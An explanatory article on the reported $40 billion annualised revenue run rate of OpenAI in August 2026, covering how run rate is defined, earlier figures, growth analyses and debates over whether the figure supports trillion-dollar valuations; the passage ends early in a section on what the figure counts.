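# OpenAI's $40 billion revenue run rate of August 2026

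## What was reported in August 2026, and the terms needed to read it

OpenAI is the American company that makes the chatbot ChatGPT. On 13 August 2026 the news agency Bloomberg reported that OpenAI was on pace for more than $40 billion in annualised revenue, roughly double its level at the end of 2025. Annualised revenue, which the press also calls the run rate or ARR, is revenue from a short recent period scaled up to a full year. A company that takes in $1 billion in a month has a run rate of $12 billion. OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public for the first time, so the figure was relevant to what those shares might be worth.

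As a private company, OpenAI does not have to publish accounts. The payments news site PYMNTS reported the day after Bloomberg's story, in *OpenAI's Revenue Run Rate Tops $40 Billion as IPO Nears* (2026), that Bloomberg's figure came from anonymous sources familiar with the company's performance and that OpenAI declined to comment.

### The report of 13 August

Accounts of Bloomberg's story differ on whether OpenAI had already passed $40 billion or was about to. PYMNTS used "tops" in its headline and "on pace" in its opening sentence. South Korea's Asia Business Daily article *OpenAI Projects $40 Billion in Annualized Revenue as IPO Nears, Accelerating Growth* describes the run rate as one that "has surpassed" the mark in one paragraph and is "expected to exceed" it in the next. The Russian-language site Vesti.az (2026) wrote only that OpenAI expects to pass it. Newsquawk's *OpenAI revenue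 run rate reached USD 40bln ahead of IPO* uses "reached", and Benzinga's *OpenAI Annualized Revenue Tops $40 Billion Ahead of $1 Trillion IPO Push* uses "has topped".

The confusion probably comes from the phrase "on pace". A company on pace for $40 billion a year already has a run rate of $40 billion, but a translator or a hurried editor can take the phrase for a forecast. OpenAI had most likely reached $40 billion by the time of the report. The web address of Bloomberg's story contains the word "tops", and Axios' *Anthropic's revenue run rate reportedly surpasses $65 billion pre-IPO* (2026), published on 17 August, reports that the rate "hit" $40 billion, citing a message that OpenAI's co-founder and president, Greg Brockman, had shared inside the company. If Axios is right about the message, the figure comes from a named executive as well as Bloomberg's unnamed sources. The difference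 between nearing $40 billion and reaching it matters little, since a company growing by 20% a month gets from $38 billion to $40 billion in about nine days.

The 20% figure comes from Brockman, who told staff in an internal announcement about a new hire, quoted by Bloomberg, that the run rate had risen more than 20% in July from the month before. That was unusually fast. The run rate grew from about $21 billion at the end of December to $40 billion at the end of July, an average of roughly 9% a month, less than half of July's pace. If July ended at $40 billion, Brockman's figure implies that the run rate in June was around $33 billion at most.

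Other statements from OpenAI also indicate that July was strong. Sarah Friar, its chief financial officer, told employees on 29 July that annualised recurring revenue that month had already exceeded the total for the second quarter, according to Quartz (2026), citing CNBC. The wording doesn't make clear whether she was comparing levels or the amounts added. OpenAI also told investors that growth had picked up since it released new models in July, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in CBINEWS's *OpenAI二季度营收增长18%，但亏损加剧* (2026). All of these claims come from OpenAI's management, and no outside auditor had confirmed the July numbers.

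Bloomberg's sources attributed the acceleration partly to OpenAI's coding software, with help from subscription sales and a new advertising business. The core consumer business was also still growing. Revenue from business customers grew faster than total revenue, rising 32% in July on an annualised basis. Axios' *OpenAI replaces revenue lead as Greg Brockman builds his presence* (2026) credits that figure to DealBook, the New York Times' business newsletter.

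Bloomberg compared the $40 billion with the run rate of Anthropic, OpenAI's closest rival and the maker of the Claude models. Anthropic had announced in May that it had crossed $47 billion. (Asia Business Daily misprints this as $4.7 billion, which is another reason not to rely on its choice of verbs.) By that comparison OpenAI was behind a company it had long outsold, and the gap was wider than it looked because Anthropic's figure was three months old. Four days later Axios relayed another Bloomberg report, that Anthropic had passed $65 billion at the end of July. Bloomberg cautioned that the two companies may measure run rate differently, and one known difference is how they record sales made through cloud providers.

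### What OpenAI sells

OpenAI began by selling ChatGPT subscriptions to individuals and later added workplace subscriptions, with extra charges that rise with use. It also sells access to its models through an API, a connection that lets other companies build the models into their own software and pay for the amount they use. OpenAI supports the free version of ChatGPT with advertising and shopping features. *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* (Friar, 2026) describes these products and prices. Accounts of 2026 often mention Codex, an AI agent that writes software, and ChatGPT Work, an agent for office tasks.

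Most ChatGPT users do not pay. On 31 March, OpenAI (2026) reported in its funding announcement that ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users and more than 50 million subscribers, or about one subscriber for every eighteen users. Enterprise revenue, which comes from business customers, then made up more than 40% of the total, and the company expected it to equal consumer revenue by the end of the year. On the day of the Bloomberg report, OpenAI (2026) said in a notice naming Dali Rajic as its new chief revenue officer that it reached more than one billion weekly users and more than two million businesses.

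### Earlier run rates

OpenAI released some of its earlier run rates, and the press reported others. Friar's January 2026 essay gives one figure for each of the three preceding years. Daily Sabah's *OpenAI says its annualized revenue hits $10 billion* (2025) includes a company statement from June 2025 and the detail that the $10 billion excluded licensing revenue. Two other reports cover that summer, *OpenAI Hits $12 Billion in Annualized Revenue* from the technology news site The Information and a DealBook report preserved in Trade The News' *Reportedly OpenAI has raised $8.3B at a $300B valuation* (2025). The Information also published the most exact figure for the end of 2025, citing two people with knowledge of the numbers.

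| Date | Run rate | Who gave it |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $2 billion | OpenAI's finance chief (Friar) |
| December 2024 | about $5.5 billion | Press report (Daily Sabah); Friar has $6 billion for 2024 |
| June 2025 | $10 billion | OpenAI (Daily Sabah) |
| July 2025 | $12 billion | Press report (The Information) |
| 1 August 2025 | $13 billion | DealBook (Trade The News) |
| End of 2025 | $21.4 billion | Two unnamed people (The Information); Friar has "$20B+" |
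| February 2026 | more than $25 billion | One unnamed person (The Information) |
| March 2026 | about $24 billion | OpenAI: $2 billion a month, times twelve |
| August 2026 | more than $40 billion | Unnamed people, through Bloomberg (PYMNTS) |

The entries are too rough for close comparison. Revenue probably did not fall between February and March 2026, because "$2 billion a month" is a round number and rounding alone can account for a difference of $1 billion a year. Growth is clear over longer periods. The run rate roughly tripled in the twelve months to August 2026, and it rose by at least two thirds from its March level in the following four and a half months.

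### The financial terms

The length of the recent period used to calculate a **run rate** matters a good deal when sales are changing quickly. *OpenAI's annual revenue exceeds 25 billion dollars, Anthropic closing the gap* (GMT8 Press, 2026) reports that, as of March, OpenAI multiplied its revenue from the past four weeks by twelve. It adds that using the best single week would have given about $30 billion a year instead of $25 billion. The article is a thin source and doesn't name anyone who confirmed the formula. If the formula is right, it slightly understates a year's revenue in one respect, because it covers 48 weeks instead of 52.

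**Recognised revenue** is the revenue a company has earned in a stated quarter or year under accounting rules. A customer who pays $240 in January for a year's subscription adds $20 to recognised revenue in each month of that year.

A hypothetical company shows how far the two measures can differ. It sells $1 million in January, $2 million in February, and a million more each month until it reaches $12 million in December. It can correctly report recognised revenue of $78 million for the year and a December run rate of $144 million, which is twelve times $12 million. The following year it will earn $144 million if monthly sales stay at December's level, $222 million if they keep rising by $1 million a month, and $72 million if they fall back to June's level.

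Quartz reports that OpenAI recognised $13.07 billion in revenue for 2025, based on audited documents, and ended the year at a run rate of $21.4 billion. The $40 billion reported in August 2026 is also an annualised rate, not revenue for the calendar year. OpenAI recognised $5.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and $6.7 billion in the second, according to the Wall Street Journal. Even if it had reached the $40 billion rate on 1 July and stayed there through December, its revenue for 2026 would be about $32 billion.

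An **operating loss** is the amount by which a company's running costs exceed its recognised revenue. OpenAI's was $12.3 billion in the second quarter of 2026, including the cost of paying staff in shares. Adding that loss to its revenue gives running costs of about $19 billion for the quarter. A net loss also includes items outside the running of the business, such as interest and tax. The $38.5 billion loss that Quartz gives for 2025 is a net loss, so it isn't directly comparable with the quarterly operating figures.

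**Cash burn** is the cash a company uses in a period beyond what its business brings in. It can be much smaller than the company's loss, since paying employees in shares is a cost that uses no cash. It can also be larger, such as when a company pays for equipment in advance. Palazzolo, Efrati and Weinberg (2025) found in *OpenAI’s First Half Results*, using disclosures to shareholders, that OpenAI burned $2.5 billion in the first half of 2025 while generating about $4.3 billion in revenue.

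An **initial public offering (IPO)** is a company's first sale of shares on a stock market. OpenAI and Anthropic had each sent the US regulator a confidential draft of the paperwork for an IPO in June 2026.

A **pre-money valuation** is the value that investors and a company agree to put on the company before new investment goes in. Adding the new money gives the post-money valuation. Converge Digest reported that OpenAI's funding round of early 2026, whose backers included the Abu Dhabi technology fund MGX, had a pre-money valuation of $730 billion. The $122 billion in committed capital brought the post-money valuation to $852 billion. At those values, the new investors would together own about 14% of the company. Commentators often divide a valuation by the run rate to judge how expensive a company is. Benzinga did this for the $1 trillion valuation that OpenAI reportedly hoped to reach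 at its listing, and got 25 times annualised revenue.

### Two readings of the figure

On the favourable reading, the $40 billion run rate is evidence of demand with few precedents. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026), written for the research group Epoch AI, argues that OpenAI and Anthropic are growing about as fast as any company of their size ever has, or faster. It notes that technology companies with more than $1 billion in revenue very rarely double it in a year.

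Sceptics accept that sales are rising but question how much the run rate shows about the business. Newsquawk, a service for financial traders, noted that companies often disclose such figures before a listing, and that a run rate can make a fast-growing company look better than it is by projecting one strong month or quarter over a whole year. The second-quarter results disappointed some of OpenAI's shareholders, according to the Wall Street Journal, because they had expected the company to close the gap with Anthropic sooner.

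Part of the disagreement is over what the figure counts. Brockman's growth rate implies a run rate of about $33 billion in June, but recognised revenue for the second quarter, multiplied by four, is only about $27 billion. A surge late in the quarter could explain some of that gap, as could a difference between the sales counted in the run rate and those counted in the accounts.

It is unclear whether the growth will last. OpenAI released a series of new models in July, the month of the jump, and cut the price of its two latest at the end of that month. The price cut could raise revenue by increasing usage, or lower it if usage doesn't grow enough.

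It remains unclear whether revenue on this scale can cover OpenAI's costs. Its revenue rose by $1 billion from the first quarter of 2026 to the second, while its operating loss grew by $3 billion.

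## The view that the figure shows unusually strong and lasting demand

People who expect OpenAI's revenue to keep multiplying worry less about its costs. They argue that customers pay for AI because it is useful to them, that almost no company of OpenAI's size has grown this fast, and that its growth sped up as revenue got larger, when growth normally slows. They conclude that a company in that position should pay for computing capacity well before it has the revenue to cover it, or it will have to turn customers away.

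OpenAI's management argues that demand is unusually strong and will last, and investors have backed that view by investing at rising prices. The best evidence on growth comes from You and Bye, whose analysis, dated 27 August 2026, covers OpenAI and Anthropic together. They do not predict that the growth will last.

### Paying customers

By August customers were paying the two companies almost $10 billion a month, which You and Bye treat as a practical measure of how useful the models already were. They argue that even if the models stopped improving, revenue would almost certainly keep rising for a while as more people and companies started using the existing ones.

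OpenAI describes demand in stronger terms. Its *Scaling AI for everyone* (February 2026) reports more than 9 million paying business users. A month later, OpenAI said an advertising trial had passed $100 million in annualised revenue in under six weeks. Bloomberg's *OpenAI CFO Sees ‘Vertical Wall of Demand’ for Products* (2026) takes its title from an interview in which Friar, the finance chief, responded to concerns that OpenAI had missed internal targets. She said the company was beating its plan "at the highest level", but would not claim that it had met every target.

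Payments are better evidence of demand than user counts, because most ChatGPT users pay nothing. A payment shows that the product is worth its price to the buyer. But OpenAI was losing money, and nobody outside the company knows how many buyers would stay at a price that covered its costs.

### Epoch AI's analysis of 27 August

The analysis appeared in Epoch AI's newsletter Gradient Updates, which publishes informal pieces that give their authors' views and not necessarily the organisation's. In it, You and Bye take run rates that the companies announced or the press reported, and calculate the factor by which revenue grew in each period.

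OpenAI's run rate tripled in a year, but Anthropic's grew faster, from $1 billion to $9 billion during 2025, and then more than tripled in the first quarter of 2026. Their combined run rate rose from $30 billion at the start of 2026 to $105 billion in August.

You and Bye combine the firms because Anthropic started far behind OpenAI and then overtook it. A small company can grow very quickly by taking customers from a large one, even if the market isn't growing. Adding their revenues together cancels out any shift between them. The two firms also make up most of the market for the most advanced models. The newsletter Exponential View put the generative AI industry at about $175 billion in annualised revenue in June 2026, and You and Bye found no other specialist model developer above $1 billion in the latest figures they had.

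The combined total roughly tripled in 2024 and grew more than fourfold in 2025. By August 2026 it had already grown 3.5-fold that year, a pace that would multiply it by about 7.5 over a full year. You and Bye call this acceleration "simply astonishing". They would have expected growth to slow from tripling to doubling, and eventually to the 20% or 30% a year of a mature technology company.

According to You and Bye, the companies' different treatment of cloud sales inflates Anthropic's part of the total. They also caution that growth may have slowed within 2026. The total nearly doubled to about $55 billion in the first quarter, then took around four months to double again. That was still faster than in 2025, but they warn that the dates and amounts are too uncertain for such calculations to be exact.

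Two explanations have been proposed for the acceleration. It may be a temporary surge that began when coding agents became good enough for serious work, around the release of Anthropic's Opus 4.5 in late 2025. After ChatGPT's launch, OpenAI's revenue similarly jumped from $28 million in 2022 to an annualised $1 billion in 2023, then grew more slowly in 2024, when it tripled. Alternatively, each improvement in the models may bring in a new round of customers, for example when agents can take on large projects or general office work. In that case, revenue could keep growing quickly for as long as the models improve.

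The projections are conditional too. If combined revenue passes $300 billion a year by August 2027 and the models keep improving until then, You and Bye expect AI to become a trillion-dollar industry eventually, even if progress stops at that point. They also extend the current trend, though they don't consider the result a reasonable forecast. If revenue tripled every year for six years, it would grow from $105 billion to about $77 trillion, which is on the scale of the whole world economy. They conclude that growth must slow within about six years unless AI reshapes the entire economy.

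### OpenAI's part of the growth

The two firms' combined total can rise quickly even while one of them loses ground, as OpenAI did. The table compares the pair's growth, as You and Bye chart it, with OpenAI's own run rates.

| Period | OpenAI and Anthropic together | OpenAI alone |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $2.1 billion to $6.5 billion (3.1 times) | $2 billion to $5.5 billion (2.8 times) |
| 2025 | $6.5 billion to $30 billion (4.7 times) | $5.5 billion to $21.4 billion (3.9 times) |
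| January to August 2026 | $30 billion to $105 billion (pace of 7.5 times a year) | $21.4 billion to $40 billion (pace of just under 3 times a year) |

OpenAI's share of the two companies' combined run rate fell from about 70% at the end of 2025 to 38% in August. It accounted for roughly a quarter of the $75 billion increase, and Anthropic for the rest. The claim that growth sped up as the base got larger is true of the two companies together in 2026, but OpenAI's own growth sped up in 2025 and then slowed.

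In February, Epoch AI projected that Anthropic would overtake OpenAI during 2026 if their growth trends continued, according to gu-log's summary of the analysis, *Epoch Data* (2026). Anthropic's annualised revenue had been growing tenfold a year since it reached $1 billion, against 3.4 times for OpenAI. Anthropic had overtaken OpenAI by May, when it announced $47 billion. OpenAI's share may have steadied after that. Anthropic's filing with the US regulator gave a run rate of about $81 billion at the end of October, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). OpenAI's run rate was roughly $50 billion that autumn, so its share was again about 38%.

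An older Epoch AI study of OpenAI alone gives a better test of the August figure. Its data all came from public sources, and its researchers rated each number "Confident" or "Likely", giving company disclosures more weight than second-hand reports. They compared a model with a constant growth rate to one in which the rate changed once, using a statistical criterion that penalises complexity. The second model scored better, with the change at the end of 2023. Revenue grew at a rate of 13.8 times a year before that and 3.2 times a year from then until August 2025, with a 90% interval of 3.0 to 3.4 for the later rate.

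The study forecast more than $20 billion by the end of 2025, and OpenAI finished the year at $21.4 billion. Extending the same trend line to August 2026 gives about $42 billion, so the run rate Bloomberg reported was close to a trend that was already a year old. In June, OpenAI was at about $33 billion, while the trend line was at $38 billion. The jump in July therefore looks more like a return to the trend than the start of faster growth.

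This is good evidence for strong demand, because OpenAI kept tripling from a much larger base. It is weaker evidence that the demand will last. Extending the line gives about $61 billion at the end of November, but the actual figure was roughly $50 billion, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Forlini's *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (2026).

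### Comparison with earlier companies

The Decoder's *OpenAI needs new scaling laws* reports that in October 2025 Epoch AI found only seven US companies in fifty years that had gone from $10 billion to $100 billion in annual sales within a decade. Tesla and Meta were the fastest, at seven years each, and Google took ten. OpenAI was then reportedly forecasting growth from $13 billion in 2025 to $100 billion by 2028 or 2029, which would mean doing it in about three years.

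OpenAI would equal the American record even if it reached $100 billion in 2032, four years later than in the faster version of its forecast. That record might be less impressive if foreign companies were included. Gradient Flow's *OpenAI's $125B Claim* says ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, reached $100 billion in six years, compared with eleven for Facebook, though it starts counting before they reached $10 billion.

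The history of other fast-growing companies also weakens the case for the forecast. Epoch AI found fast-growing companies that had reached $10 billion in annual sales but had yet to pass $40 billion, including the vaccine maker Moderna and the gas exporter Cheniere Energy. Growth on this scale is rare, which makes OpenAI's record more impressive but also gives reason to doubt its plans. The comparisons also use a full year's sales, whereas OpenAI recognised only $12.4 billion in the first half of 2026.

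Up to August 2026, cautious forecasters had done worse than optimistic ones. In May 2025, the forecasting company FutureSearch (2025) expected a run rate of $39 billion by mid-2027, with an 80% chance of a figure between $11 billion and $70 billion. OpenAI reached that level about a year early. Ma (2025) described Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, hinting at $100 billion in revenue by 2027. Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, a large investor in OpenAI, said OpenAI had beaten every business plan he had seen from it.

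OpenAI also raised its long-term projections. In November 2025, it expected about $200 billion in revenue in 2030 (Fortune, 2025). By February 2026, it expected more than $280 billion for that year (Fortune, 2026). EconoTimes' *OpenAI Revenue Projection Reaches $105 Billion by 2027* (2026) includes an unverified projection that revenue will reach $100 billion in 2027, at least a year earlier than in the plan Epoch AI studied.

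The newer target is hard to reconcile with the autumn results. If OpenAI starts 2027 with a run rate of $50 billion that grows by a constant dollar amount each month, it would have to end the year at about $160 billion, more than three times where it started, to earn $105 billion in 2027. OpenAI has tripled in a year before, but from a much smaller base. Forlini reports that its run rate at the end of November was about 20% below internal expectations.

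### The case for spending ahead of revenue

OpenAI has to arrange computing capacity years before it can use it. If a company expects demand to triple every year and capacity takes two years to arrive, it must order nine times what it needs today. If demand then grows by only half each year, the company will need 2.25 times today's capacity and will have ordered four times what it needs. The case for early spending depends heavily on the growth rate.

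Friar argues that past growth justifies the risk. OpenAI's computing capacity, measured by the electricity it draws, rose from 0.2 gigawatts in 2023 to 0.6 in 2024 and about 1.9 in 2025. Its run rate rose in proportion, at about $10 billion per gigawatt in each of the three years. She believes more capacity would have brought in customers faster. OpenAI describes a "flywheel" in which computing power produces better models, which bring in more revenue to pay for more computing power.

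The match between the two series is striking, but three data points can't show which caused which. A company that rents more computers whenever its sales rise would produce the same pattern. Friar believes OpenAI lost sales for lack of capacity. That is plausible, and as finance chief she could see unmet demand that outsiders can't, but her essay gives no figures for it.

Supporters also argue that annual losses hide a sound business. cobazpost (2026), a blog analysis of OpenAI's finances, attributes this argument to Altman and to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Suppose a model costs $1 billion to develop and then earns $2 billion more than it costs to run. The model has paid for itself, but if the company spends $4 billion on its successor in the same year, it still reports a $2 billion loss. Fortune reported in late 2025 that Friar had said OpenAI could break even if it wanted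 to. The cobazpost analysis cautions that chief executives can be expected to describe their own companies' finances favorably. The argument also holds only if spending on new models eventually stops multiplying or each new model earns enough to pay for the next.

Brockman testified that OpenAI would spend $50 billion on computing in 2026, triple the amount in 2025, according to Epoch AI. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* also estimates that OpenAI's spending is tripling each year. OpenAI's revenue was growing at about the same rate, so it was keeping up with spending on computing but not outgrowing it.

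OpenAI expects data centre capacity in the "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027. If revenue stays at $10 billion per gigawatt, 12 gigawatts, the example Epoch AI uses, would correspond to a run rate of $120 billion. Friar says OpenAI limits the risk of overbuilding by committing money in stages as demand appears and keeping its contracts flexible. The Decoder suggests that a revenue shortfall could force OpenAI to rethink its deals with the chip companies Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom.

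### Investors who bought at high valuations

Large investors accepted the argument. In February 2026, Amazon invested $50 billion and Nvidia and SoftBank invested $30 billion each, at the $730 billion pre-money valuation. By the time the round closed in March, OpenAI had also raised more than $3 billion from individuals through banks. In November, investors reportedly added $11 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*).

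These investors could probably see more of OpenAI's finances than the public, so their decisions are some evidence about demand. But Amazon and Nvidia, which supplied $80 billion of the February money, also sell OpenAI computing services and chips. They can profit from its spending even if their OpenAI shares do poorly, so their investment is weaker evidence than the same sum from an investor that doesn't sell to OpenAI.

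Thrive Capital, a venture firm that has long backed OpenAI, was selling part of its stake in the company when the $40 billion figure came out. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Thrive Capital's first investor letter* that one of the firm's funds had grown to about $3.7 billion because of OpenAI and the rocket company SpaceX. Venture funds often sell some of a successful holding to return cash to their investors, and Thrive kept the rest of its shares.

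## The view that the figure says little about the business

Aswath Damodaran, a finance professor at New York University who publishes his own valuations of well-known companies, thinks run rate is the wrong number to watch, even if demand is strong. According to *万亿估值背后的“数字口径游戏”*, a Chinese summary by 董 (2026), Bloomberg quoted him in an article of 10 October 2026. He compared the attention to run rate to studying a kindergartner's report card, and said that focusing on run rate at all was a mistake. In his view, disputes over how to calculate it avoid the more basic question of how much OpenAI and Anthropic must sell to cover their spending and justify valuations above $1 trillion.

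Critics often treat three separate complaints as one: that companies can calculate run rate more or less as they like, that profit can't be judged from revenue without knowing costs, and that OpenAI's valuation requires far more growth than the company has shown. A perfect definition of run rate would not prevent OpenAI from losing money, and the company could become profitable but still be worth less than investors paid.

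### A loose measure

No accounting standard defines run rate. Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*, reports that OpenAI combines income from active subscriptions with a projection of how much customers will use its products. In September 2026, news outlets widely reported that OpenAI's run rate was $70 billion. In October the figure dropped to $50 billion, though nobody had reported a fall in sales. Mills (2026), in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, explained that the higher number came from an attempt to count sales through partners the way Anthropic does.

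Denise Dresser, then OpenAI's chief revenue officer, made the same complaint about Anthropic in an internal memo, claiming that its treatment of cloud sales inflated its run rate. Morningstar's *OpenAI, Anthropic Highlight Revenue Gains as IPO Hype Builds* notes that such attacks are easy to make because private companies disclose little about their methods.

Run rates can also differ greatly from a year's actual sales. Anthropic had about $4.6 billion in sales in 2025, while its published run rate had passed $9 billion, according to documents seen by Bloomberg. OpenAI expected about $35 billion in revenue for 2026, so treating $50 billion as the year's sales would overstate them by more than 40%. Fast growth can produce such a gap without any exaggeration.

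Mark Luschini, chief investment strategist at the American brokerage Janney Montgomery Scott, complained to Bloomberg that investing becomes very hard when such an important company is partly a "black box". His concern also applies to people who invest in other technology companies. Chip makers depend on OpenAI's orders, and technology shares fell on 8 October partly because of the confusion over its revenue. Investors in those companies had no accounts from OpenAI to check the figures against.

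Publishing accounts would answer much of this complaint. Mills wrote that public-market investors will prefer actual revenue to run rate, which she considers far more suitable for early-stage startups. Martin Peers, a columnist at The Information, wanted both companies to list soon for the same reason, and wrote in *Anthropic's Revenue Growth Suggests OpenAI Is Overvalued* that their habit of announcing annualised figures was "getting old". Damodaran is less concerned about the accounting, and his main objection would remain even if every company used the same formula. He told Bloomberg that a company can reasonably count partner sales either way if it is consistent and explains its method.

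### Revenue without costs

In *It's the Silly Season on Wall Street*, the economist Dean Baker (2026) mocks a Financial Times calculator that valued Anthropic by multiplying its expected revenue by a number the reader chose. The method ignores costs, a problem Baker illustrates with an old joke about a man who buys apples for 10 cents, sells them for 5 and plans to make up the difference on volume. If Anthropic had $300 billion in revenue and $300 billion in costs, a multiple of five would value it at $1.5 trillion even though it made no profit.

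Baker is a little unfair to the method. The calculator's multiples came from other companies, so anyone who uses one is assuming that Anthropic's profit margins will eventually resemble theirs. But the calculation provides no evidence for that assumption.

In August, the economist Torsten Slok estimated that companies making AI models and applications had an average operating margin of −59%, meaning they spent $1.59 for every dollar of revenue, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI's margin in the second quarter was roughly −180%, including the cost of paying staff in shares. Slok argued that investors were funding the AI boom's profits, because the profitable companies sold to model developers that paid with money raised from investors. A rising run rate is compatible with this account, since customers can spend more every month without covering the cost of serving them.

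Anthropic's prospectus, filed on 26 October and analysed in Damodaran's *The Anthropic Prospectus Arrives* (2026), contained many facts that cannot be learned from a run rate. Computing costs had fallen from more than 250% of quarterly revenue to 48%. Five customers supplied a quarter of the company's revenue, and it had committed to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on future computing. The fall in computing costs was good news, so looking only at revenue can make a company seem worse than it is, as well as better.

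Profit figures can also mislead. Anthropic reportedly told investors it had made an operating profit in the second quarter, but Mills pointed out that this figure excluded the cost of paying staff in shares. The reported profit also came largely before a series of expensive computing deals.

Damodaran argues in *The Scaling and Profitability Trade off* (2026) that many venture capitalists want young companies to grow first and worry about profit later, and that this tendency has strengthened over the past two decades. A founder who keeps the company small needs little outside money and can keep control of it, but may miss a much larger market. Whether rapid expansion was worth its cost becomes clear only when the company later tries to make a profit.

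### The revenue needed to support $1.25 trillion

OpenAI's reported November valuation of $1.25 trillion is 25 times a run rate of $50 billion and about 36 times the $35 billion in revenue expected for 2026, and neither multiple is inherently right or wrong.

In *OpenAI*, a July note for the research firm PitchBook, Rolfes (2026) calculated the run rate OpenAI would need to be worth $1 trillion. It was $29 billion at the revenue multiple from the March funding round, $49 billion at Anthropic's multiple, and $67 billion at 15 times revenue, which Rolfes associates with a mature platform. By the autumn, OpenAI had reached $49 billion but was still about a quarter short of $67 billion. Rolfes cautions that Anthropic's multiple would be higher if Anthropic counted cloud sales as OpenAI does.

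A revenue multiple makes sense only with some assumption about profit. If OpenAI eventually keeps 25% of its revenue as profit after tax, a price of 25 times revenue would be 100 times earnings, which is very high unless earnings will grow a great deal.

A lower earnings multiple is more reasonable once growth has slowed. If investors pay 25 times earnings at that point, a company worth $1.25 trillion needs $50 billion in annual earnings. At a 25% margin, that requires $200 billion in revenue, four times OpenAI's autumn run rate.

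But OpenAI doesn't have that revenue yet, and investors expect a return while they wait. For a 10% annual return without dividends, $1.25 trillion must grow to about $3.24 trillion in ten years. At a price of 25 times earnings, OpenAI would then need about $130 billion in earnings, or $520 billion in revenue at the same margin. The table shows the revenue needed at other margins and after a shorter wait, assuming the same return and multiple.

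| After-tax profit margin | Growth has already slowed | Growth slows by 2030 | Growth slows by 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | $330 billion | $490 billion | $860 billion |
| 25% | $200 billion | $290 billion | $520 billion |
| 35% | $140 billion | $210 billion | $370 billion |

If investors will pay only 15 times earnings, every figure in the table rises by two thirds. The figures also assume that OpenAI issues no more shares. If it increased the number of shares by a quarter to pay for its losses, it would need a quarter more revenue to give the November investors the same return.

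OpenAI projects more than $280 billion in revenue in 2030, close to the $290 billion in the middle of the table. The November price is therefore defensible if OpenAI meets that projection with a 25% profit margin. Revenue would have to grow about 70% a year for four years from the $35 billion expected in 2026.

Damodaran's own assumptions require more revenue than the table's method does. In his August slides, *Change is easy, making money off change is difficult!* (2026), he considers a $2 trillion price for Anthropic, with a 30% after-tax margin and a required return of 10% a year. Anthropic would need close to $1.2 trillion in revenue if the market matures in ten years, and close to $2 trillion if it takes fifteen. Under the same assumptions, OpenAI's $1.25 trillion price requires revenue of about $750 billion in ten years or $1.25 trillion in fifteen. At the same 30% margin, the table's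 method gives only about $430 billion in ten years, because it uses a price of 25 times earnings when the market matures, while Damodaran's figures imply about 14.

The claim that the valuation needs more growth than OpenAI has shown is only partly right. Going from $35 billion to $520 billion in ten years takes growth of about 31% a year, and OpenAI has recently been tripling its run rate. But it hasn't shown that it can keep growing for another decade from a much larger base, or that it can make money.

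Valuations look harder to justify for the industry as a whole. Even if the leaked run rates are right, AI products and services bring in only about $250 billion a year, Damodaran wrote in *The AI Trade Deconstructed* (2026). In his slides, he estimated that the companies selling them were worth a combined $5 trillion or so. With a 20% margin and a ten-year wait, they would need $5 trillion in annual revenue to justify that valuation, about twenty times what they have now. In *AI Companies Are In a Race Against Time* (2026), the economists Bernstein and Cummings likewise think the revenue needed to justify the industry's spending looks "implausibly large". OpenAI could still do well if its competitors failed, but the companies can't all be worth their current prices unless the market becomes enormous.

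All of these estimates depend on guesses about the distant future. The finance academic Ludovic Phalippou doubts that anyone can make useful ones for a company whose main product barely existed a few years ago. In *Anthropic at $1.4 Trillion?* (2026), he argues that the inputs to such valuations usually matter far more than the mathematics. Damodaran's estimates for Anthropic support this. He valued the company at $1.48 trillion by assuming revenue near $1 trillion in 2036, according to 金融界's *“幼儿园小朋友”要冲万亿营收？* (2026), a Chinese news report. His revenue estimates for that year ranged from $200 billion in the worst case to $1.5 trillion in the best.

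That valuation also shows that Damodaran doesn't reject trillion-dollar prices for AI companies on principle. In December he said OpenAI would find it very hard to list at $1 trillion, according to 东方财富网's *专家警示：AI龙头明年迎来“现实检验”，OpenAI万亿上市难度很大！* (2026), a Chinese account of an interview. But he also called creating two trillion-dollar companies within a few years an amazing achievement, and said neither would be a failure if its value settled at $1 trillion.

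### Why investors still use run rate

Investors in young companies pay for sales they expect in the future, because current profits are small or negative. In *How does the market value an AI harness?*, the venture investor Tomasz Tunguz compared five fast-growing companies with run rates between $35 million and $1.4 billion. He found that investors generally valued them at 25 to 125 times their run rates. OpenAI's multiple of 25 is at the bottom of that range. But multiples normally fall as companies get larger, and OpenAI's run rate was about 29 times that of the largest company in the comparison.

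OpenAI is also growing faster than most earlier giants were at their peaks. In *Trillion Dollar Market Caps*, written in late 2025, Damodaran found that companies reaching record stock market values had almost always grown their revenue by less than 10% in the preceding year, except for Microsoft in 1999 and Nvidia in 2024 and 2025. OpenAI's faster growth is a reason to pay a higher multiple of its sales, but it also makes the price more vulnerable to a slowdown.

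Run rate is also more current than the accounts. In August 2026, OpenAI's latest full-year accounts covered 2025, and even its second-quarter results did not include July's jump. Investors treat run rate as the clearest signal of demand for the two companies' products, according to *OpenAI revenue gap sparks fresh scrutiny of AI valuations* in Hürriyet Daily News.

A flawed measure can still show whether sales are rising or falling if a company calculates it the same way each time, because any constant overstatement cancels out in comparisons between months. You and Bye documented a tripling of OpenAI's run rate in a year, which is too large for small changes in method to explain. Run rate can also show a slowdown. Landymore cited it as evidence that growth had stalled, since OpenAI's run rate was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier.

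Consistency becomes harder to judge as the business changes. A subscription brings in a fixed amount each month, but spending on usage can rise or fall quickly. If usage-based spending makes up a larger share of OpenAI's revenue, more of its run rate will depend on the company's projections, even if the formula stays the same.

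## What the $40 billion counts

Subscriptions are the simple part of a run rate. Some subscribers cancel and others join, but the total usually changes slowly, so last month's sales are a good guide to next month's.

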